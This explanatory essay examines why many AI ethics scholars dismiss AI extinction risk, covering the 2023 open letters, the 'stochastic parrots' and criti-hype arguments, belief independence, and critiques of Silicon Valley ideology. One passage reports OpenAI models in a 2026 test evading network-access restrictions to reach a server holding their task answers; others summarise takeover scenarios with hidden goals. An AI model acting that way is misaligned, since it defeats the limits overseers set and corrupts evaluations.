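# Why many AI ethics scholars dismiss extinction risk, and how independent their agreement is

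## Who dismisses extinction risk, and why it matters how they came to agree

Extinction risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction. Some of the world's best-known computer scientists consider it a serious danger. Many of the researchers who study how AI affects people today reject that claim or object to the attention it receives. They often give similar reasons, saying that the fear relies on exaggerated claims about the technology and that it comes from a philosophy and a Silicon Valley subculture they distrust. Versions of those reasons appear in a handful of influential texts. An outsider who hears the same conclusion from hundreds of scholars therefore has reason to ask how many of them reached it independently.

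Many writers use the broader term "existential risk", which often covers a permanent loss of human control or potential as well as extinction.

### The two research communities

AI ethics scholars study fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI. A typical paper might examine an algorithm that wrongly denies people healthcare, or a language model that spreads falsehoods. Their main venues are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) date both conferences to 2018. They collected 937 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES up to July 2025. There is also a looser group of critical scholars of technology. Many of them come from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how social forces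 shape science and technology, and they tend to ask who builds a system, who profits from it and who is harmed by it.

AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and many of them take extinction risk seriously. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics and AI safety both took shape in the mid-2010s and were both influenced by science and technology studies (STS), but safety research also draws on Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect their 1,780 safety papers largely from the websites of laboratories and individual authors, and they note that the newest work often circulates as preprints and blog posts. A doctoral student could easily train in one field and rarely read the other's literature.

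Roytburg and Miller argue in *Mind the Gap!* (2025) that safety researchers treat alignment, the task of making AI behave as it should, as a problem of control, while ethics scholars treat it as a problem of justice. This contrast describes the core work of each field better than the work at its margins. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups write a lot about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and some people belong to both.

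### The letters of 2023

The disagreement predates the public quarrel. In the podcast interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

The dispute reached the newspapers in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether it should risk losing control of its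 civilization. The same paragraph also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. The letter called for independent audits, watermarks for synthetic media, and liability for harm, policies that would have fit in at FAccT. It eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

The institute cited twelve works to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. One was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Its authors did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March four of them published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The other three were Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google.

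Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, and pointed out that they had made some of them two years earlier. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their complaint that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They named three current harms that they said the letter did not address: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduce oppression and endanger the supply of information, and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands. The charge is not wholly fair, since the letter's first question is about machines flooding information channels with untruth. Their deeper objection was to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time, which they called a dangerous ideology and blamed for the focus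 on hypothetical risks. They also objected that a footnote to the letter listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, when eugenics has already done serious harm. They wanted regulation that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when media are synthetic, and answer for what their systems produce.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that day that more than 350 people had signed. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement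 Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, but the statement itself did not mention them.

In June the executive committee of FAccT and members of its community responded with their own statement. They asked policymakers to build on years of existing research and did not mention extinction. The statement had over 150 signatures when VentureBeat published *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, and later had more than 250.

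### Three kinds of dismissal

"Dismissal" is a convenient word for three claims that different critics made in this exchange, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others.

One argument for dismissing extinction risk is that the risk is not real. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that the true threat from AI is wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". In November 2026, Gebru told Duran about having to explain to the press that "magical machine gods don't exist". When reporters ask how she knows, Gebru replies that she is not the person they should be asking. She is putting the burden of proof on those who predict such a machine, who she thinks ought to show that it is coming.

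A critic can also hold that extinction is not the priority, whatever its probability. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Someone could put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still agree with her, although the position gets harder to defend as the probability rises. Roytburg and Miller call the usual form of this view the distraction argument, according to which existential risks draw limited talent, funding and attention away from harms that fall mostly on marginalized communities. In their account, the argument includes the claim that those risks are improbable, so what looks like a judgment purely about priorities can also depend on a judgment about likelihood.

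The remaining claim is that the framing itself does harm. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues wrote, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do, which leads people to trust a chatbot's output uncritically, and that it makes the machine look responsible instead of the people who built it. Gebru has since put more weight on motive. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her as saying that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies get to shape the rules that should bind them. She could be right even if the danger were real. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas say in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary* (2024) that corporations can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI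 for financial gain whether or not the stories are true.

One person may well hold all three views, as Gebru seems to, but agreement on each is evidence for a different claim. If a thousand scholars agreed that talk of extinction helps large companies, an outsider would learn something about that talk but little about how likely extinction is.

Many scholars who put present harms first would not describe themselves as dismissing extinction risk. That label comes mostly from people worried about extinction, who apply it both to people who aren't worried and to people who are but have other work to do first. The FAccT statement says its signers' research "has long anticipated harmful impacts of AI systems" at every level of capability. The signers include Gebru; Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who are known for their work on catastrophic risks from AI; Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre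 for the Study of Existential Risk; and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also signed the extinction statement. Another signer, Alondra Nelson, is a former acting director of the White House science office. According to VentureBeat, Nelson shared a working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserve urgent attention. A signature on the FAccT statement is therefore poor evidence of dismissal in any of the three senses.

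### What a copied answer is worth

The Center for AI Safety said it wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. This appeal to numbers was reasonable, because most people cannot assess the technical arguments themselves, and expert opinion is evidence for them. The strength of that evidence depends on how the experts formed their opinions.

In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett explains this with the example of a logic exam. A student cannot solve one of the problems and decides to cheat. Three friends sit nearby, all good at logic and about equally so. Anna has answered not-p, while Beth and Chad have answered p. If the student knows nothing else, the student should write p.

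Barnett gives no figures, but suppose that each friend gets such problems right four times out of five, that their mistakes are independent, and that the student starts out thinking p is as likely to be true as false. Each answer then shifts the odds by a factor of four towards whatever it supports. Anna's and Beth's answers cancel out, so Chad's makes the odds four to one in favour of p, a probability of 80 percent.

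Now suppose the student saw Chad copy from Beth. Chad's paper would have matched Beth's whether she was right or wrong, so anyone who has seen hers learns nothing from his. The odds return to even, and they would stay even if ten more friends copied from Beth. Philosophers on opposing sides of the debate accept this basic point. Barnett quotes Adam Elga, who considers it "completely uncontroversial", and Thomas Kelly, who writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

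Beth is as likely to be right as she was before Chad copied her answer, and Chad's answering p is no reason to doubt p. The student loses only the extra confidence that came from counting two people.

An AI ethics scholar who reads a critique, tests it against years of research and finds it persuasive has done some work that Chad skipped. People may also agree because they have looked at the same facts. Responses to the pause letter in spring 2023 show signs of both influence and separate judgment. On the day Gebru and colleagues published their reply to the letter, Axbom (2023) urged readers to study it, quoted a long passage and told anyone interested in generative models to follow its authors. In April, the research institute Data & Society published its own response, *AI Harms Are Already Here*, which referred readers to the statement by "our friends at DAIR" for an account of the harms.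 The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, however, had probably made a similar complaint before the reply was published. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* gives the number of signatures on the pause letter as over 1,000, while the reply gives it as more than 2,000. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore probably did not draw on the reply, but they could have read the Stochastic Parrots paper, which had been out for two years.

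Agreement is also hard to measure because some scholars may not voice their doubts. Bristow and colleagues warn of pluralistic ignorance, where people keep quiet because each believes that nobody else in the community shares their doubts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that hostile exchanges between the two fields can crowd out mixed or uncertain positions. If this happens often, scholars will seem to agree more in public than they do in private, even if they formed their opinions independently.

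How much an outsider should change their view of extinction risk on learning that many AI ethics scholars dismiss it depends partly on how independently those scholars reached that position, and they may have a lot in common. Their independence doesn't settle whether they are right, since a view they all took from one paper could be correct and a view they each reached alone could be wrong. Readers who can judge the arguments directly have less need to know how many scholars agree. The number matters a good deal to everyone else, including most voters and legislators, and the same question about independence applies to the hundreds of people who signed the extinction statement.

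## The critique of AI hype

Many scholars who dismiss extinction risk begin by arguing that a language model learns which words tend to follow which, so it can write fluently without understanding anything it writes. On this view, the companies that sell these models profit when people mistake fluency for intelligence. A warning that a model could wipe out humanity makes the model sound even more powerful, so the public should trust the warning about as much as an advertisement.

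Several people contributed parts of this argument between 2020 and 2025. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-signed the reply to the pause letter, helped write three of the four main texts.

### What a model can learn from text

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller set out the claim about understanding in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They separate the form of a language, its written marks or sounds, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the intents that speakers use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A language model trains only on the expressions. The intents concern things outside the text, so Bender and Koller conclude that no quantity of text alone can teach a model to understand it.

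They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and an intelligent octopus taps the line. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one person will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It manages small talk well. But when an angry bear chases the other islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them, the octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

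Bender and Koller allow an exception that matters more now than it did in 2020. They argue that a model that reads only the text of computer programs cannot learn what the programs do when they run. But some programs come with tests that state the correct output for a given input. A learner equipped to use those tests could conceivably pick up some of the meaning, because it has more than form to learn from.

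Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) brought the point about form to FAccT in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about how big a language model should be. The largest model they listed had about 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, more than 4,000 times as many as a leading model from 2019. They cited an estimate that training one system, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They also argued that text from the web overrepresents the views of people who already have power, and that the datasets used to train such large models are too big for anyone to document properly.

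The critique addresses whether language models understand language because this affects how people use their output. Bender and colleagues argue that the models succeed only at tasks they can approach by manipulating linguistic form, while people tend to read meaning into whatever the models produce. They use "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to what the words mean.

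The paper does not include extinction among the risks it describes. It covers language models, which it defines as systems trained to predict strings of text, and makes no forecast about AI in general. A critic can reasonably come away doubting that such models are on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But that is the critic's own inference, and anyone who cites the paper against extinction risk is using it to support a claim it did not make in 2021.

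### Criti-hype and the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, supplied the link between hype and alarm about technology. *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics who engage in it accept a company's inflated claims about its product but call the product harmful instead of beneficial. In one of Vinsel's examples, people who warn that social media platforms can control their users' minds are repeating what the platforms would like advertisers to believe.

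The people Vinsel had in mind were largely academics and journalists, including scholars in Vinsel's own field, STS. Vinsel discussed them again in a 2024 essay, which, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, faults progressive academics who decry the harms of technology and then choose to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet. An AI ethics scholar could find this criticism uncomfortable. Others soon applied the idea to predictions of doom. A Vice podcast featuring Vinsel introduced criti-hype with the example of an artificial general intelligence that fires the nuclear missiles or turns everyone into paperclips.

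Applying "criti-hype" to AI companies' own staff stretches the term further. In Vinsel's original cases, a critic believes a seller's exaggerated claims. When an employee of an AI company warns of extinction, the critic works for the seller, so anyone making the accusation must argue that the employee has a motive to exaggerate as well as being mistaken.

Critics suggest two motives that AI companies may have for warning of extinction. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such a warning can also advertise the technology's power. A customer might suppose that a machine able to outwit humanity could also handle business tasks such as accounting. The other motive is to escape blame, a concern that Gebru and colleagues had raised in their reply to the pause letter. In a Guardian interview reported by Fortune (2023), Gebru said that a company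 can claim its product is too powerful for anyone to predict, even though the company chose how to build it and did so for profit.

Bender and Alex Hanna combine these arguments in *The AI Con* (2025). The host of a KQED podcast describes the book as dividing AI enthusiasts into boosters, who expect utopia, and doomers, who expect collapse and extinction. Bender and Hanna reject both positions. They argue that both camps believe an immensely powerful machine is coming and disagree only about whether it will help or harm people. If language models merely recombine text, no such machine is coming and the disagreement is moot.

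In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) sorts claims about AI by valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (where it is heading). Boosters and doomers differ on valence but agree that AI will be extremely effective. Bender and Hanna's rejection of both groups assumes that both are wrong about effectiveness, an empirical claim that evidence about what the systems can do could overturn. Morris lists "AI Denial" beside "AI Hype" and "AI Doom" as a common narrative that deserves criticism.

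The word "criti-hype" relies on the same assumption. A warning about a product is criti-hype only if the claims it repeats are inflated. Anyone who calls the fear of extinction criti-hype is therefore already assuming a position on how capable AI is or will become, and can't use the label to support that position.

### The argument in autumn 2026

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and posted that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who stayed at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. The news attracted attention from people who did not usually follow AI and gave critics of hype a new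 case to examine.

The writer Richard Seymour took it up on 16 September in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which quotes Vinsel's definition and applies it to Coxon and Hubinger. His main argument is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He describes the model as a fixed mathematical function that runs when somebody uses it. He is responding to the usual story of AI takeover, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine picks up an unintended goal in training, hides it, and later acts on it. In his view, researchers may describe a model as wanting things, because the description predicts its behavior well, but they then mistake the description for a cause that could produce further wants, such as survival or power. He thinks criti-hype exploits that mistake.

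In *The extinction pitch*, the same essay as republished by Africa Is a Country, Seymour (2026) remarks that apocalyptic talk has not hurt AI companies' valuations, and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion.

Gebru made the commercial argument more bluntly on Democracy Now! on 1 October. She said Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

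A week later, in the Prospect magazine article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball asked why journalists had questioned the source of the warnings so little. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us cannot comprehend, which leads reporters to assume that the people who make the technology know best. Ball quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and says the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger concerns this framing rather than their probabilities.

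The three pieces have much in common, including suspicion of the industry, and two of them explicitly draw on Vinsel or Bender. But their arguments depend on different claims. Seymour's argument fails if AI systems can behave as though they had dangerous goals, and Gebru's description of the products is wrong if they are reliable. Ball could be right about how the press treats experts even if Hubinger's estimate is correct.

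### How much a motive explains

Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and the critics mostly accept this. Seymour grants that they believe what they say. Ball suggests that Silicon Valley's leaders have come to believe their own myth. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, has come to think from conversations with sources connected to the companies that a real commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behavior.

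The sincerity of people at AI companies weakens the comparison with advertising but does not fully refute it. People tend to believe what suits them, and a company that hires those who think AI is the most important technology in history will employ many people who sincerely believe it. An outsider can reasonably give their opinion less weight for that reason.

How much a motive weakens the employees' warning as evidence depends on how likely they would have been to issue it even if there were no danger. Suppose, for illustration, that employees in Hubinger's position would warn of extinction 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Their warning then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the argument from motive succeeds completely, they would warn just as often in either case, and the warning leaves the odds unchanged. It could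 lower the odds only if employees were more likely to warn when there is no danger, and nobody has argued that. A reader who thought extinction had a 5 percent chance before Coxon resigned, and who accepts everything the critics say about motive, should still think it has a 5 percent chance.

It is also unclear whether the warnings sell anything. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks readers to imagine the Ford Motor Company announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing, because less cautious manufacturers exist. Newport means to show how absurd the AI companies sound, but Ford would never make that announcement, because it would lose customers. Most industries with a dangerous product have preferred to play the danger down. Seymour answers that AI is different, since a technology able to destroy the world seems worth a massive share of the world's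 investment. That may be right, but Anthropic's valuation doesn't settle the question, because investors may value the company for its products and put up with the warnings. The leaders of Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, who have at least as much AI to sell, have mostly dismissed the danger or made light of it, which is hard to explain if the warnings are so good for business.

Fear of extinction can also turn people against AI companies, which makes it a risky form of marketing. The technology journalist Brian Merchant is certain that AI will not exterminate the human race, but in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) he suggests that the idea may help fuel the movement against big technology firms.

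Many of the people who warn of extinction have no AI product. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and in September he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, runs a nonprofit called Evitable and wants a moratorium on further development. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he says in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026). Coxon had quit, and Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in the days after the resignation, the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

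Other warnings came from the political left, where the industry has few supporters. Eight days before Seymour's essay, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that AI poses existential risks, in a broad sense that includes extreme disruption to work, and that managing them would mean confronting the industry's concentrated power. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding opponent of corporate power with no share in the industry's profits, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) presented the panel as the latest stage in a "descent into doomerism".

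A determined critic can find self-interested motives for these people too. Professors enjoy attention, nonprofits need donors, and the work of a pioneer like Hinton seems more important if it might end the world. But such motives are common on all sides, and an outsider who ignored everyone with something to gain would have almost nobody left to listen to. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have a book to sell, *The AI Con*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, echoes Gebru by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture and of using gloomy predictions to raise money.

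A better reply is that people outside the companies absorbed the idea from the same culture as people inside them. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres develop this explanation in their critique of what they call the TESCREAL ideologies. But an argument about where a belief came from cannot show that the belief is false, and only the claim about capability could do that.

### The capability premise in late 2026

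On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. The problem had been prestigious for generations, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), and the title is fair. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

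A human expert, Levent Alpöge, steered the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he did so until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude still played a large part in proving something that no mathematician had managed to prove in 167 years, and it could not have been parroting an existing proof, because nobody had written one.

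Bender and Koller could defend their argument by pointing out that it concerned meaning as they defined it. A proof in Lean is almost pure form, since it consists of symbols that follow strict rules, and a model could produce one without connecting any symbol to a communicative intent. Their exception may also apply, because developers now train models partly on whether their programs run and their proofs pass the checker. These models no longer learn from text alone, so the 2021 definition of a language model doesn't fully describe them.

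Either defense gives up a premise that the critique of extinction risk needs, which is that a lack of understanding limits what a system can do. If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis by manipulating form, then manipulating form can accomplish much more than readers of *Stochastic Parrots* were likely to suppose. Breaking into a computer is also largely a matter of producing the right symbols in the right order. Even if "it doesn't understand" is true in the sense that Bender and Koller defined, an outsider may learn very little from it about what the system can do.

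Seymour's thermostat example has a similar problem. A chess program doesn't want to win the way a person does, but it still beats people who play against it. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke into a server at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Seymour, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards relaxed. The models inferred that the server held the answers to their tasks and worked out how to get around the restrictions on their network access. Seymour concludes that they did as their instructions required and that "nothing went rogue", and blames OpenAI for sloppiness, which seems fair. But if software with no inner goals can get around a restriction because it blocks a high score, then the absence of inner goals is little reason to feel safe. Newport draws a more modest lesson, that the attack shows the sort of harm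 to expect soon, which is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". That may well be right, but it is a judgment about how far the trend will go, and the nature of language models doesn't settle it.

Gebru's charge of unreliability has better support. Four days after Alpöge released the proof, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that people find easy, which they gave to 18 models. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question, the average for those five fell to 86 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks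 measure a model's best performance without showing its worst.

The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so models will look less reliable on it than they are on ordinary questions. Still, a system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis and then misreads a simple picture is not all-knowing, and Gebru is right to object when anyone sells it as such.

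Unreliability affects the risk of extinction because taking over the world would presumably require many steps. If a plan had 20 steps and a system got each one right 86 percent of the time, it would complete the plan about 5 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it would succeed about two times in three. The exam did not measure steps in a plan, so this only illustrates how quickly small errors add up. They add up less if the system can notice a mistake and try again, as it can in Lean, where a faulty line fails the check and does no damage. A failed attempt to seize a power station would be more conspicuous, and might get the system shut down. However, companies are giving these systems more and more to do, and a capable machine that goes wrong unpredictably is also dangerous.

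Together, the two results make the premise a poor reason for confidence. In 2021, someone could point to models that became incoherent after a few paragraphs and reasonably ask how they could threaten anybody. By December 2026, the evidence still supported the claim that AI is erratic, but no longer supported the claim that it only rearranges what people have already written. Critics who want to call the danger impossible now need a different reason, although the results do not show that extinction is likely. A machine can be superb at mathematics and never come close to the power or independence that a takeover would need.

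### When many people rely on one premise

An error in a shared premise affects every argument that relies on it. Suppose ten scholars dismiss extinction risk because each accepts that language models cannot do anything truly new. Each may have reasoned flawlessly from that premise and added original work on topics such as the politics of data centers or the history of automation. If the premise is wrong, all ten still lose that support for their conclusion.

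If there is a 30 percent chance that the premise the ten scholars share is false, there is a 30 percent chance that all ten lose their grounds at once. Adding more scholars who rely on the same premise would not reduce that risk, even if there were a thousand of them. If the ten had relied on ten unrelated premises, each with a 30 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten premises were false would be about six in a million.

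Scholars can arrive at the same premise independently. Someone who spent 2021 testing language models would have seen many failures and might have come to agree with Bender after careful work. But a scholar who repeats that conclusion in 2026 without repeating the tests is relying on how the models behaved five years ago, as is everyone who cites that scholar.

A claim can also lose its qualifications when it is cited. *Stochastic Parrots* discussed systems that predict text, and Bender and Koller made an explicit exception for learners that get some feedback besides text. The phrase "stochastic parrot" conveys neither qualification, so a reader who knows only the phrase could easily take it as a finding about any new AI system.

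This weakens only the arguments that use the premise. Whatever Claude has proved, scholars can still object that AI companies dodge liability, or that extinction talk distracts from people whom AI is harming now, because those objections concern priorities and framing rather than the odds of extinction.

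## The critique of longtermism and Silicon Valley ideology

Commercial motive does not easily explain why people with no AI to sell fear extinction. Other critics attribute this fear to a belief, developed in and around the Californian technology industry, that computers will soon transform the human condition for better or worse. They argue that anyone who absorbs this belief will find the end of the world easy to imagine.

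The main texts date from 1995 to 2024. They contain a few claims about what AI could do and many more about the people who talk about AI. The claims about people can be true without making extinction any less likely.

### The Californian Ideology

The British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron wrote *The Californian Ideology* (1995) when few people had used the internet. They described "a loose alliance of writers, hackers, capitalists and artists" on the American West Coast who had merged the hippies' love of personal freedom with the yuppies' love of the market. These people expected digital networks to make everybody "both hip and rich". Technological determinism, the belief that technology alone determines how a society develops, united these ideas. Barbrook and Cameron thought the belief made it easy to ignore the racism, poverty and pollution in California itself.

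In *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Schneider (2023) interviewed Barbrook about the essay and explored its debt to *The German Ideology*, in which Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels traced the ideas of German philosophers to the way people lived and worked. Barbrook and Cameron similarly traced the ideas of programmers and designers to their working conditions. Many of them had high pay and a lot of freedom but only fixed-term contracts, so a philosophy that praised both rebellion and enterprise suited them.

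Barbrook and Cameron also checked whether the philosophy was correct. Its believers credited the free market with the digital revolution, and Barbrook and Cameron replied that the internet had depended almost completely on federal money for its first twenty years. That reply applies no matter who credits the free market or why.

The Californian ideologues were optimists, and "The Californian Ideology" criticizes the utopia they promised. It mentions in passing the "post-human" philosophers of the "Extropian cult", who wanted to use technology to take people beyond ordinary human limits. Nearly thirty years later, extropianism became the first E in the acronym TESCREAL.

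### Fear as a self-portrait

By the middle of the 2010s some people in the industry were talking about doom as well as utopia, largely because of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book arguing that a machine much smarter than people could destroy them. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski answered the book in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). People still share the talk, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it this June.

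Cegłowski asks the audience to imagine that strangers in robes come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems airtight. The listener can take what Cegłowski calls the inside view and judge the case on its merits, or take the outside view and conclude from the visitors' beads and unison speech that they belong to a cult. He then criticizes the fear of superintelligence from each view in turn and tells the audience which he is using, a distinction that few later critics have drawn as carefully.

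His inside arguments are about machines. Bostrom's scenario, as Cegłowski reconstructs it, requires an AI that wants to improve itself whatever its other goals are, and can do so at the speed of electronics. Cegłowski doubts that an intelligent machine would necessarily want to improve itself, because his smartest roommate did nothing but lie around and play World of Warcraft. He also doubts that it could. Nobody can become a better neurosurgeon by operating on the part of their own brain that does neurosurgery, he argues, and an AI may be just as interconnected. Finally, he argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s.

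These arguments are directly relevant to whether AI could cause extinction, but they vary in quality. The emus survived one campaign, but people have wiped out many other species, often without meaning to. Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. That complaint was reasonable in 2016, but it is weaker now that researchers have real systems to study, including the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's server.

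Cegłowski's outside arguments are about the people who believe in the risk. He says they have built a religion for atheists, with an all-powerful being, an urgent deadline, several routes to immortality and a need for donations. He also thinks some of them have begun to behave like the machine they fear, and gives Sam Altman as his favorite example. He compares them to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who play with flashlights and mistake their own shadows on the tent for a monster outside.

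Fourteen months later the science fiction writer Ted Chiang developed much the same idea in a BuzzFeed News article, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017). He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up destroying civilization to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies behave the same way, pursuing one goal obsessively, growing exponentially and ignoring the damage. He says they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He does not think the warnings are a cynical distraction, because Mark Zuckerberg, who had good reason to want one, was relaxed about AI. He thinks the fears are probably genuine but not a sign of a real threat.

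Neither Cegłowski nor Chiang cites *The Californian Ideology*, and Chiang doesn't cite Cegłowski. Chiang may have come across the tent somewhere, or he and Cegłowski may have had the same thought independently while observing the same industry.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang a month later in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander says he rarely concludes that a patient is projecting, because the accusation is so easy to make and so often wrong. To show how easy this is, he argues that black holes are a fantasy, and that physicists imagine stars sucking up everything around them because star scientists like Einstein suck up all the money in a university. He adds that Hollywood celebrities worry about global warming and Hollywood has a harassment problem, but nobody would conclude from this that the climate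 is fine.

Alexander also disputes that the fear began with Silicon Valley's billionaires. He says it began with Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, and that the billionaires came to it later.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread the essay, and that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI to introduce them. That describes most of it fairly. But Chiang also says that the fears reflect no real threat, and his comparison with corporations supports that claim poorly. If corporations made of ordinary people can pursue a goal at everyone else's expense, and governments struggle to stop them, then powerful systems with bad goals already exist and are hard to control, which someone worried about AI could also point out.

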